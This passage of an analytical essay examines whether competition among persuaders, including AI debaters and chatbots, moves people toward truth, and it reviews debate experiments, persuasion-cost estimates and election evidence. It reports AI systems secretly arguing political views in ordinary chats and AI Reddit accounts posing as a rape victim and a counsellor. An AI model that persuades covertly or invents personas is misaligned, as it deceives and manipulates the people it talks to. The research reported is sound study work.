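These voters understand how the builder designed the study, and accepting approved plans is still their best choice given what they know. An opponent who wants fewer plans accepted can commission a second study that separates the good plans from the bad ones among those 60, which reduces the number accepted to 30. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's model, more competition generally means more information, provided that any persuader can run any investigation, including one that builds on a rival's. Wu and Ye, in *Competition in Persuasion*, tested a similar situation in the lab and found that two competing persuaders revealed more in total than one did. The first persuader also relied less on vague evidence when a second would follow.

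This result depends on listeners knowing how each study works and drawing the right conclusion from it. *A Model of Competing Narratives* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2020) instead assumes that people are drawn to hopeful explanations. In the model, a narrative is a causal story linking a policy to its consequences, and people adopt the combination of story and policy with the best predicted outcome. Suppose countries with high tariffs tend to have thriving factories. One story is that tariffs helped the factories, and another is that countries with powerful manufacturers tend to adopt tariffs. Both fit the same statistics, but only the first gives voters reason to hope that tariffs would help. An opponent can't change their minds by proving the statistics again, because nobody disputes them.

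In a later paper, *News Media as Suppliers of Narratives (and Information)* (2025), Eliaz and Spiegler model media that choose both facts and stories to keep their audiences engaged. Rivals can still have some effect against appealing stories. In *Competing Narratives in Action*, Angrisani, Samek and Serrano-Padial studied beliefs about how to avoid infection and found that conflicting information influenced whether people switched narratives. They explain their data with a model in which people are motivated to hold certain beliefs, so a listener can respond to a rival's argument without being the ideal reasoner that Gentzkow and Kamenica assume.

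### Counter-speech in newspapers and courtrooms

Counter-speech can help even people who hear only one side, if enough other people hear both. In the 1870s, the New York Sun reported that a company called Crédit Mobilier had bribed members of Congress, most of them Republicans. Democratic papers repeated the main facts, while a Republican paper in Albany called the story a lie. At first, people who read only Republican papers were much less likely to learn what had happened. But many city readers bought more than one paper, and Republican editors risked their credibility by denying what those readers could see elsewhere. According to Gentzkow and Shapiro, the Republican papers eventually reported as many of the key facts as the Democratic ones, so people who read only those papers learned the truth too.

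This worked because readers punished newspapers for being wrong. Gentzkow and Shapiro distinguish people who choose a like-minded source because they think it is accurate from people who choose it because they enjoy it. Those who want accuracy will leave when a rival exposes a serious distortion, but those who enjoy the slant already knew about it and will stay. Counter-speech also works better against a false report than against spin, which is harder to refute conclusively.

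Even readers who care about accuracy can miss a correction. In a footnote to *Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas*, Goldman and Cox mention research suggesting that error notices in physics journals do little to stop mistakes from spreading through later work. Physicists have training and professional reasons to get things right, so newspaper corrections probably do even less for the general public.

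Goldman and Cox end their article by comparing a free market in speech with an adversarial system such as a trial. In both, opposing parties present one-sided cases. But a court imposes many of the conditions that made the harbour vote work. Jurors must hear both cases, each side can demand documents from the other, and witnesses who lie risk prosecution. A judge can also exclude evidence that is more likely to mislead the jury than to inform it. If trials are good at finding the truth, that is evidence for competition under strict rules rather than for competition alone.

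Trials depend partly on markets, because richer parties can pay for better lawyers and more of their time. Goldman and Cox add that faults in choosing jurors or exchanging documents can lead a court away from the truth. It is also hard to measure how well trials inform people, because jurors who want to send a message may vote for a verdict they don't believe. Kartik and colleagues' result suggests another problem: because preparing evidence for a trial is expensive, an opponent's presence may sometimes discourage a party from presenting it.

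### Experiments with two AI debaters

Researchers have tested opposed arguments most directly in AI debates, where two language models argue for different answers and a judge chooses between them. They developed debate to help people supervise AI systems more knowledgeable than themselves, but it also provides evidence about the marketplace of ideas. They usually compare it with a single AI adviser assigned to argue for one answer, which is wrong half the time.

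*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) asked 68 people to judge contested claims about COVID-19. Half had mainstream views of the disease and half were sceptical of the scientific consensus. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the human judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

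The table shows the percentage of answers that human judges got right, first without help and then with it. In the story experiment, the first figure comes from judges who saw only the question and the possible answers.

| Experiment | With one adviser | With a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues: stories | 60 → 78 | 60 → 88 |
| Rahman and colleagues: COVID-19 claims | 61.4 → 60.0 | 63.2 → 70.1 |
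| Carro and colleagues: scientific developments | 51.3 → 48.8 | 41.3 → 57.6 |

Debate improved accuracy in all three experiments, while a single adviser helped only in the first. But judges in the last experiment started below the 50% expected from guessing, and they were still wrong about two times in five after the debate. When Carro and colleagues asked another group a related question that the debate hadn't covered, 58.4% answered correctly, a result that could have been chance.

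Khan and colleagues also used AI judges to test how debaters' persuasiveness affects accuracy. They had models write up to 16 versions of an argument and another model pick the most convincing. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because debaters with the right answer improved more than their opponents did. When judges heard from only one adviser, a more persuasive adviser made them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues had similarly found that selecting a chatbot's most persuasive replies made the chatbot less accurate when nobody argued back. Greater persuasive skill may therefore improve accuracy if the persuader faces an opponent.

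Khan's debaters could prove that their quotations were real, because software checked them against the story and marked the genuine ones. The researchers told judges to trust only those. Khan and colleagues warn that without this tool, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. The COVID-19 debaters could cite reference documents, which are weaker proof, and the debaters in Carro's experiment had no special access to evidence. Judges' accuracy after a debate was 88% in Khan's experiment, 70% in the COVID-19 experiment and 58% in Carro's. We would expect this pattern if proof matters, but the experiments differ in too many other ways for it to be more than a hint.

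In the COVID-19 experiment, judges who had the wrong answer switched to the right one about 75% of the time when a lone adviser argued for it. Debates corrected fewer mistakes, from a third among confident judges to about 60% among unsure ones, because someone was also defending the wrong answer. But when a lone adviser argued for the wrong answer, about half of the judges who had the right one abandoned it. Debate is therefore worth having as protection when people can't tell whether their adviser is honest, though someone who already has a reliable adviser may do better without it.

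With debate, the share of sessions in which judges with mainstream views changed a right answer to a wrong one fell from 23% to 9%. Sceptical judges became more accurate with either method, and the difference between the methods was small enough to be due to chance. These results are better than we might expect if people only wanted support for their existing beliefs, though the participants were judging specific claims for a study and had no audience to please.

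### Where debate fails

Debates do not always help the people or AI models judging them. Carro and colleagues note that short debates in earlier research failed to help people with hard reading questions, and that judges who had the same information as the debaters often did as well without a debate. In their own experiment, some AI judges improved and others got worse. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, but Gemma, a small Google model, fell from 72% to 48%.

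Debate can fail because judges stop checking. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports experiments in which an AI judge assessed answers to coding and logic problems while another AI criticised them. Debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at recognising right answers and the judge tried to verify the criticism. Some judges took the criticism on trust instead, and checked far less often once a critic had spoken. If people behave in the same way, two fluent chatbots could make a reader feel well informed and less inclined to look anything up. Where debate did help, a single independent critique provided most of the benefit and further rebuttals added nothing measurable, so effective counter-speech may need only one good reply.

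Debate may also be the wrong format for listeners who find it hard to follow. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. The weakest AI judges did about 6% better with this method than with debate, while stronger judges did slightly worse.

In Carro's experiment, small groups of people who read a debate and then discussed it were no more accurate after talking than before. Counting their separate judgements worked better. When the researchers gave more weight to confident judges, the groups' accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it.

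There is less evidence about political opinions. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who argued for their own side against an AI that took the other side softened their position and thought better of their opponents. That may be good for civility, but anyone who was right to begin with may have moved away from the truth.

### Whether AI supplies the missing opponent

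Cheap AI can supply an opposing case when nobody could previously afford to make one. Residents who object to a developer's plan may have no publicist, but they can now produce a competent reply in minutes. Listeners with a chatbot can also ask it for the best case against what they have just heard. Better models may also strengthen the right side of an argument. When human judges chose the wrong answer in Khan's debates, the most common reason was that the debater with the right answer had argued poorly, usually by choosing bad quotations.

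A reply still has to reach the people who heard the original claim. In the experiments, researchers showed the judge both sides. But a campaign has no reason to let opponents join its chatbot's conversations, and a voter who found the chatbot convincing may see no need to ask for another view. Private conversations, like Milton's whispering from house to house, also make it harder to know what needs an answer. In the Crédit Mobilier scandal, every editor could read what the other papers had printed. A campaign can't read what a rival's chatbot told a voter, and the chatbot may have told the voter's neighbour something different.

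Public debate meets the condition about opposed interests more often than the other conditions in the harbour example. On most contested issues, somebody gains by exposing each side's errors, though not when both major parties prefer silence or when the people who would lose are too few or too scattered to organise. Speakers can prove some claims, such as how a senator voted, but not others, such as what a tariff will do to wages over ten years. Few people hear both sides in full, and speakers outside courts and regulated industries seldom face a penalty for leaving something out.

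AI mainly makes opposing persuaders easier to supply. It can't make a long-range forecast provable, and it doesn't oblige anyone to listen to a rival. We should therefore expect competition between AI persuaders to work best in settings like a public debate over a figure in a published budget, where both sides can cite the same page and the audience hears both. It should work worst when rival chatbots make forecasts to different voters in private.

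## What persuasion costs once the words are nearly free

A residents' group can use a chatbot to answer a developer's brochure for almost nothing, but it still has to get the answer to the people who read the brochure. That takes postage, advertising space or volunteers' time. Brazeal imagines a curve for each idea that relates the money spent promoting it to the number of people who believe it. Some people will believe the idea before anyone spends anything. The first few thousand dollars probably win over those who were nearly convinced already. Later believers probably cost more because the people who remain are hostile or not listening.

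Brazeal leaves open whether it costs less to convince people of a truth than of a falsehood. The marketplace of ideas works only if it does, and by enough to make up for differences in funding. If it costs $50 to convince someone of a true claim about the town's water and $100 to convince someone of a false one, and each side spends $100,000, the truth gains 2,000 believers and the falsehood 1,000. But if a company spends $300,000 on the falsehood, it convinces 3,000 people. The conspiracy-theory experiments suggest that truth's cost advantage is small when a persuader can invent evidence and larger when it can't.

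### What the machine replaces

The cost of winning one believer depends on three quantities:

cost per person persuaded = (production cost + exposure cost) ÷ persuasion effect

Both costs are per person reached. The effect here is the extra share of people who end up on the persuader's side. An average shift of five points on a 100-point scale doesn't fit the formula, because everyone could move slightly without anyone changing sides.

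Suppose a campaign spends $0.50 per person on writing and $5 on getting each person's attention, and persuades 5 people in every 100. It spends $5.50 ÷ 0.05, or $110, for each person persuaded. If AI cuts the writing cost to a cent, that falls to about $100, a saving of 9%. If the campaign had instead been paying someone $40 to hold each conversation, it would have spent $900 for each person persuaded, and switching to AI would cut that to about $100, a saving of 89%.

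Mass advertising is closer to the first case. A $10,000 film shown to a million people costs a cent per viewer, so cheaper production would save little per viewer. Shown to 1,000 people in one village, the same film costs $10 per viewer. AI should therefore save the most on conversations and on messages for small audiences.

For the debates between AI and human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues paid professional canvassers £140 an hour, or about £23 for a ten-minute conversation and £33 for a 14-minute one. That was generous, and ordinary canvassing is presumably cheaper. The researchers also paid the listeners about £12 an hour, or £2 for ten minutes. In the fundraising experiment, the AI increased donations by about 21 pence per person. A charity that had to pay £2 for each listener's time would have lost money on those donations even if the AI were free. The experiment capped donations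 at £1, so a real appeal might raise more, but the listener's time would still cost more than the AI's text.

### Published estimates

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared the cost of persuading American voters with chatbots and with conventional ads. It used the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. In the main survey experiment, a chatbot and a video of a teacher each raised support for a policy on college fees by about 13 points, and about 5 points remained a month later.

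The researchers then tried to find out what it would cost to get people to talk to a chatbot. They ran two sets of ads on Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and one set offered people $1 to chat. They also priced conversations with members of Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid surveys. For comparison, they used YouTube ads that viewers can't skip.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per person persuaded |
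|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, through Meta ads | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, through Meta ads offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

Running the model accounted for only about five cents of each conversation. If that cost vanished entirely, the $74 would become $73.

The chatbots look cheaper here largely because the comparison discounts the ads' effect but not the chatbots'. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect in a survey would survive in the real world, where viewers can look away. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. They used 1% for the ads but assumed that the chatbots would keep their whole effect, and they acknowledged both choices. At 14%, the ads would cost about $7 per person persuaded. To match that, a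 chatbot that cost $2.39 per conversation would have to persuade about a third of the people it talked to, and those people would have to stay persuaded.

It is reasonable to reduce the chatbot's estimated effect by less, since someone who types replies to it is at least paying attention. But if both methods lost the same share of their effect, the ads would be roughly 50 to 75 times cheaper per person persuaded. The price of the ads is uncertain too. The figure of $50 per 1,000 views came from people who had bought ads in the 2024 election, while Google's figures were $2.70 to $8.10. At Google's prices, the ads would cost about $5 to $16 per person persuaded, even with the largest reduction in their estimated effect.

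These calculations used models from 2024 and early 2025. When Chen and colleagues tested newer ones in August 2025, the chatbots moved opinion on the same college-fee policy about one and a half times as far as a campaign ad did. If that advantage lasted, the chatbot figures would fall to between about $32 and $49. Even that would not change the outcome of the comparison if the ads keep 14% of their effect. The newer experiments measured opinions only immediately after the conversation, so they can't show whether the advantage lasts.

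Finding enough willing listeners may be harder than paying for them. When the researchers offered people $1 to chat, 8,253 saw the ad and 73 conversations reached a second user message, a rate of less than 1%. At that rate, showing the ad to 130 million American adults would produce about 57,000 votes. Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for 5,500 votes. A month of YouTube ads could reach 42 million people, which would produce 21,000 votes under the harshest discount and about 290,000 under the middle one.

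These figures shouldn't be taken as market prices, but they suggest that a campaign would gain more from a cheaper way to reach people than from cheaper text, which is already almost free.

### Attention is the scarce good

Any number of people can hold the same idea, but an hour someone spends with one speaker is unavailable to others. Parsons treats competition in the marketplace of ideas as competition for attention, and reconsiders campaign spending as a way to get access to that attention. On this view, cheap writing makes the competition harder because more speakers want the same hours.

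Advertising prices tend to rise before an election, when several campaigns want the same viewers. Suppose two rivals each save $1 million on staff and writing and spend it all on ads. If the number of available viewers doesn't change, each campaign may just pay more for the audience it already had, and the savings would go to the companies that sell the ads.

Hackenburg and colleagues also note that digital content tends to vary much more in reach than in persuasiveness, so exposure can matter more than skill in persuading a whole population. One post may reach a thousand times as many people as another, but even the best AI in their experiments was only about three times as persuasive as an untrained person. They expect platforms to introduce stricter identity checks as AI improves, which would make it harder for an automated persuader to reach people.

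### The relative price of a fabrication

Cheap writing also affects what people choose to write. Hemel described a gap in cost between truths and falsehoods, and cheaper writing widens that gap in relative terms unless research gets cheaper too. Suppose a true report costs $100 to research and $10 to write, while a fabrication costs only the $10 to write. The true report then costs 11 times as much. If the cost of writing falls to $1, the true report costs 101 times as much. But if AI also cuts the cost of research to $5, the true report costs only 6 times as much, making truth relatively cheaper than it was before AI.

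The effect of these ratios depends on the readers. In Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025), in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, the economists model news producers who earn money from visits. Some readers recognise every falsehood and ignore it, and the rest can't tell true reports from false ones. When both groups place the same value on news, the condition for producers to publish only true reports turns out to be simple:

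share of readers who recognise falsehoods + (cost of a fabrication ÷ cost of a true report) > 1

If a true report costs 11 times as much as a fabrication, more than 91% of readers must be able to recognise falsehoods. The threshold is 99% at a cost ratio of 101 to 1 and 83% at 6 to 1. The last column below shows the model's results if 90% of readers can recognise falsehoods. It uses Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's illustrative value for how quickly extra news stops attracting extra reading time.

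| | True report | Fabrication | Cost ratio | Fabricated share of new content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 110 | 10 | 11 to 1 | 19% |
| Cheap writing | 101 | 1 | 101 to 1 | 99% |
| Cheap writing and research | 6 | 1 | 6 to 1 | 0% |

The model simplifies by assuming that each reader is either always fooled or never fooled, and it leaves out the damage that a fabrication does to a producer's reputation, so its results are not forecasts. But it shows why it matters so much whether AI makes research cheaper as well as writing.

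The model also assumes that readers who can't spot falsehoods automatically give a larger share of their time to producers who publish more. If producers have to pay for attention, the cost ratios matter less. Suppose getting any report in front of its readers costs another 500 units. A true report then costs 610 units and a fabrication 510 before AI, and 601 and 501 once writing is cheap. The true report costs about 1.2 times as much in both cases. Cheap fabrication should therefore do the most damage where content spreads for free. But even there, making up a story was never expensive, and many false posts already go unnoticed.

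Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet think AI has clearly made lies cheaper relative to truth, citing AI-generated news sites and clickbait images. These examples show that fabrication is cheap, but not how much AI has reduced the cost of finding things out. In their conclusion, they list the relative cost of lies among the quantities researchers still have to measure. A model can read 10,000 pages of court records in an afternoon, but it can't persuade a frightened employee to talk to a reporter. The facts also change, so somebody has to keep collecting them.

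Even if research becomes cheaper, people may do less of it. When a chatbot summarises an investigation, readers have less reason to visit the newspaper that paid for it. If the investigation now costs 6 units but brings in only 5 units of advertising revenue, the newspaper won't do it. *Generative AI, Information Supply and Quality Online* (Krasowski, 2026) models both effects, with AI making content cheaper to create but drawing visitors away from the websites that publish it.

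### New speakers and the owners of the channel

Poorly funded speakers have the most to gain from cheap production. Suppose a decent leaflet used to cost $2,000 to write and design. A tenants' group with $2,000 could produce one but not distribute it. With AI, the group can spend the whole sum on reaching 400 people at $5 each, and if the leaflet persuades 5% of them, it wins 20 supporters. A property company with $2 million reaches about 400,000 people and wins about 20,000 supporters with or without AI. Even with AI, the company wins a thousand times as many supporters as the group because its budget is a thousand times larger.

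That is a gain for anyone who thinks more points of view help to expose errors. The group might know something about the building that nobody else does, and one of its 20 supporters might be a reporter. But some new speakers will have nothing true to say. In McAdams's model, making it easier to circulate ideas helps only if enough of the new ideas are good.

Nyhan, Pan and colleagues argue in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) that AI will help weaker organisations produce content and monitor what others are saying, but will have much less effect on what people see or believe. They expect most people to keep following little political news, and lasting changes in public opinion to remain difficult to achieve on a large scale. This is a prediction rather than an experimental result, but it fits the cost estimates, in which a conversation costs cents to produce and finding someone to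 take part costs dollars.

Cheap conversation could also take an advantage away from small groups. A cause with many committed supporters can send volunteers to talk to people for free, while a richer opponent without them has to pay canvassers. If AI cuts the opponent's cost from $900 to $100 per person persuaded, the opponent can buy persuasion that used to depend partly on conviction. Volunteers may still be better at persuading people they know. But the number of people willing to give up an evening for a cause gave some indication of how much they cared about it, which the number of chatbot conversations would not.

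Persuasion is much cheaper for anyone who already has an audience. The campaign in the earlier example, which pays $5 for each person's attention and a cent for AI writing, spends about $100 to win a supporter. If attention were free, it would spend 20 cents. A company that runs a popular chatbot is close to that position because people come to it with their questions. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. Such a company would not need to buy ads to begin a political conversation, though it might lose customers if they noticed it was trying to influence them.

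The company could also influence a contest without openly taking part. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides use the best models, the suppliers can tilt the result by deciding which positions a model will argue for. Klonick and DiResta (2026) argue in *Invisible Source Skew* that unseen decisions by AI companies are reshaping what information reaches people, and that these decisions get far less attention than foreign propaganda or low-quality AI content. Nyhan and colleagues warn that governments that control AI development could also build their preferred account of events into the models.

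### When rulers can afford to move opinion

The advantage of controlling distribution could change what powerful people want the public to believe. In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) models a ruling elite that needs majority support to carry out a policy and can pay to shift opinion. Large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones. The elite also knows it may want the opposite policy later.

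Suppose the elite wants to abolish a tariff that 80% of the public supports, and getting its way is worth $5 million. In the model it needs only an even split, so it has to move opinion by 30 points. Moving opinion by 10 points costs $1 million, by 20 points $4 million and by 30 points $9 million. If the elite cared only about this decision, it would leave opinion alone, because the shift costs more than the result is worth. If AI halves the cost of persuasion, the 30-point shift costs $4.5 million and becomes worth buying.

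Once opinion is evenly split, the elite has a reason to keep it there, because it would need to persuade very few people if it later wanted the tariff back. Kunievsky proves that a single elite in this model never pushes opinion further from an even split, and that it approaches the split faster as persuasion gets cheaper. He calls this a "polarization pull". Polarization here refers only to how evenly the public is divided, not to how much the two halves dislike each other.

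The result is more complicated when two elites with opposite aims take turns in power. An even split is convenient for whichever one governs next, so the one in power now may prefer a majority too large for its rival to overturn. With the original costs, a rival would pay to move opinion by up to about 22 points, so 73% support would be safe. If persuasion cost a quarter as much, the elite would need about 95% support. At a tenth of the original cost, the rival could afford to overturn even unanimous support. Kunievsky's simulations of a longer contest fit this reasoning. A broad consensus can survive while persuasion is expensive because neither side will pay to break it, but once persuasion is cheap enough, both sides push the public toward an even split.

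Nothing in the model pushes opinion toward the truth, although the elite may mean well. A government that learned a vaccine had become unsafe would also benefit from being able to change public opinion quickly. But the public in the model has no evidence of its own, and a closely divided public is as easy to move away from the right policy as toward it.

The model also assumes that opinion, once an elite has shifted it, stays the same until somebody pays to shift it again. The experiments suggest that such shifts fade. In the debates with experts, most of the AI's effect had worn off within five to ten months. If an elite's influence faded that quickly, it would have to keep paying to hold opinion near an even split, and might do better to wait until it needed a majority. Cheap writing wouldn't reduce its costs by much if it still had to buy attention. Kunievsky's argument applies best to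 a government that can already reach most of the population through its own broadcasters, schools or chatbots and can repeat a message for as long as it likes.

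## AI persuasion in elections and everyday life

A company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't have to buy its users' attention, so it should be the persuader best placed to benefit from cheap AI. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested what such a company might achieve by slipping political arguments into people's ordinary chatbot use.

Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used the unmodified chatbot, then had one conversation with an AI that openly tried to change their minds.

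Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot moved people's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how spread out people's answers are. If it were 30 points on a 100-point scale, the covert chatbot would have moved people by about one point and the open conversation by about 11. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

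Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. The open conversation was about as persuasive as we would expect from earlier experiments, so the weak covert result doesn't seem to come from participants who were unusually hard to persuade. That weak result also suggests that a chatbot company's free audience is less useful to a persuader than it looks, because users who want help with a spreadsheet aren't giving the chatbot their attention for an argument about taxes.

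### What a small average can hide

The covert chatbot could argue only when the policy came up. If it came up for every participant, 0.034 is the effect of hearing the chatbot's arguments. But if it came up for only one in ten, the effect on those people would have been about 0.34, almost as large as the effect of the open conversation. Covert arguments would then be persuasive but rarely made, rather than weak. The difference matters for predicting what would happen outside the experiment, because a company that didn't mind being noticed could steer conversations toward the policy. A fourth group, whose chatbot argued openly whenever the policy came up, would help separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having few chances to argue.

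An average can also hide movement in both directions. If 12% of participants moved half a standard deviation toward the chatbot's position and 5% moved the same distance away from it, the average shift would be 0.035 standard deviations. The open conversation also came at the end of the eight weeks, when the effects of some of the covert chatbot's early arguments may already have faded. The comparison is fair for judging lasting effects, but it may understate the covert arguments' immediate effects.

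The estimate of the covert effect also has statistical uncertainty. If the three groups were about the same size, the usual formula gives a margin of error of roughly 0.09 standard deviations, or somewhat less after adjusting for people's initial opinions. The true effect could therefore be zero or around 0.1, but it is very unlikely to be near 0.36.

Kalla tested one policy for two months. A company could tilt its chatbot's answers on dozens of subjects for years, and small shifts in users' opinions might add up to a different view of a party. They might also fade one after another, as most of the effects in earlier experiments did.

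### Covert accounts on Reddit

People on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView post an opinion and invite strangers to change their minds. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to join these arguments. According to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the accounts' comments, 34 accounts posted more than 1,500 comments over four months. They tailored their replies to each user's age, gender, ethnicity and politics, as inferred from earlier posts. After the experiment ended, moderators and users objected to the concealment, the invented identities and the profiling, and the researchers scrapped the study.

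*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch 2026), an assessment for the research organisation Forethought, ranks the accounts at about the 98th percentile of the forum's users for changing people's minds. OpenAI had earlier tested the same model, GPT-4o, by paying people to rate written arguments of the kind found on the forum, and it scored at about the 78th percentile. The AI apparently did better among real users than in a controlled test.

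Lying may be part of the reason. One account claimed to be a rape victim, another a trauma counsellor, and another a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Linch considers the experiment unethical but, for that reason, more realistic than most, since people who use AI to manipulate others won't follow a university's ethics rules.

The result is weaker evidence of how well AI persuades the general public. People who post on r/ChangeMyView have asked for an argument, so they are more like Kalla's open-conversation group than the covert one. The percentile compares the AI with other commenters, many of whom presumably write only a line or two, and it doesn't measure how many people changed their minds or for how long. Also, no one randomly assigned readers to the AI or to a human.

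*How Far Did They Go?* sorts the accounts' tactics into the identities they adopted, their rhetoric and their appeals to how people think. At least some of the accounts had instructions to disregard the ethics of what they were doing. This kind of analysis can document a false biography but can't show that the biography was what persuaded people. In the large British experiments, tailoring arguments to the listener added very little, which suggests that the arguments themselves accounted for most of the persuasion on Reddit too. But inventing a life story is a different tactic from tailoring, and it could be more effective.

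### Propaganda without much of an audience

Government campaigns to influence foreigners aren't bound by research ethics rules, so they should show what AI can do for a determined and dishonest persuader. *Generative Propaganda* (Wack et al., 2025) examines a website with ties to Russia that began using generative AI to produce its articles. The site then published more articles and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones.

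That is good evidence that AI made the propagandists more productive without making their work worse. But the people in the survey read the articles at the researchers' request, so their responses aren't evidence that the site changed more minds, which would require people to come across the extra articles on their own.

Many influence operations fail to reach people beyond their own accounts. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence campaigns that used its models. None of the five campaigns scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many such operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because no one else was replying. Tadepalli also mentions hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China. Tadepalli doubts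 that a stranger's one-line slogan ever changed anyone's mind about the issue, which seems plausible but is a guess.

OpenAI can report only the campaigns it catches, and clumsy ones are easier to catch. A campaign that used another company's model, or ran a freely available one on its own computers, would not appear in OpenAI's records. Still, a covert campaign that reached millions of people would have left traces on the platforms where they saw it, so any undiscovered campaigns probably reached fewer people.

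### The 2024 and 2026 elections

Before the 2024 elections, commentators predicted that AI-made falsehoods would badly disrupt them. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a review for the Knight First Amendment Institute, found that the predicted effects did not appear. They argue that other influences mattered much more, including politicians' willingness to lie. This counts against the most alarming forecasts, but a review of election outcomes can't rule out effects of a fraction of a percentage point, and the models it covers are now two years old.

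Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 US midterms, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, according to Nieman Lab's November 2026 article *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads*. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party accounted for about 90% of the spending.

The $187 million mostly reflects what campaigns paid to get ads seen, which they would have had to pay whoever made the ads. AI also did not necessarily do the persuading. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, a Fortune article from October 2026, describes uses ranging from substitutes for stock footage to a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. Generating a background wheat field for an ad is very different from having a chatbot answer a voter's objections for ten minutes.

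Tadepalli nevertheless treats the election as a test of AI persuasion. Campaigns acknowledged that the AI ads were not very effective. Republicans did most of the spending and lost heavily. Tadepalli argues that if AI ads had been winning people over late in the campaign, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points.

This argument shows little more than that AI ads didn't overwhelm everything else. Suppose the ads gained Republicans half a point while an unpopular government lost them six. They would still have lost badly, and the half point would have gone unnoticed. Polls can miss for many reasons, including who answers the phone and who turns out to vote. The sum was also small by the standards of American campaigns. Simon and Altay put spending on the whole 2024 election cycle, which included a presidential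 race, at more than $15 billion, about 80 times as much.

Text messages come closer to the conversations in the experiments. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns that gave AI agents approved material and instructions on how to talk to voters. The agents could hold thousands of conversations a day, record what people cared about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in heavily Republican West Virginia, used them although he wanted to limit the building of data centres and called himself "personally pretty against AI". He hoped the texts would help voters feel that someone was listening.

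In the one campaign whose figures Tadepalli reports, only 1.7% of the people who received such texts replied, and 10% to 20% of those kept the conversation going for an hour or more. At those rates, a campaign that texted 100,000 people would get 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations. Even if each long conversation worked as well as Kalla's open conversation, which moved 21 people in 100, the campaign would win over 36 to 71 people.

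Tadepalli concludes that the texting didn't work, but a low reply rate measures exposure, not whether the texts changed opinions or votes. To measure that effect, a campaign would have to text a random selection of people and compare their opinions or votes with everyone else's. The texts might have done better than the reply rate suggests if people read them without answering. They might also have done harm, since a campaign that irritates many more voters than it persuades may not benefit overall. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research on AI persuasion requires participants to view the message and doesn't measure whether they consider it legitimate. In an experiment with 1,800 people in the United States and Britain, they examined how people may penalize a campaign for using AI and for trying to persuade them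 at all.

Changing someone's opinion is also different from changing what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI conversations had sizable effects on both political attitudes and behaviour. But it starts from the premise that nobody had established whether the two go together, and effects on attitudes may be a poor guide to effects on actions. For example, a chatbot that is excellent at changing people's views on a tax might be mediocre at getting them to vote.

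### Why people are hard to move in large numbers

Simon and Altay draw on a long record of campaigns without AI that had little effect. In 2017, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who later ran the eight-week chatbot experiment, combined the results of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising. Their best estimate was that these had no effect on whom Americans vote for in general elections. In another experiment, a campaign showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with only small effects on who turned out. When researchers removed political ads from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election, they found no effect on turnout, political knowledge or opinions of the candidates.

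According to Simon and Altay, voters arrive at an election with loyalties, group identities and a lifetime of experience, and one more message makes little difference. People usually adjust their beliefs only slightly when they learn something. Repetition doesn't reliably overcome this. In one study, repeated exposure to false statements by Donald Trump made Republicans more likely to believe them and Democrats less likely.

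These findings are mostly about choosing between well-known candidates in general elections, where voters already have plenty of information and a party to guide them. Persuasion may be easier in a primary, where all the candidates belong to the same party, or in a vote on an obscure local measure. It can also work when people agree to talk. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2016 field experiment in which Broockman and Kalla durably reduced prejudice against transgender people through doorstep conversations. Residents could have shut the door, so the result doesn't depend on people who were paid to take part. A chatbot that holds a real conversation is more like a canvasser than an ad, though a text is much easier to ignore than a person at the door.

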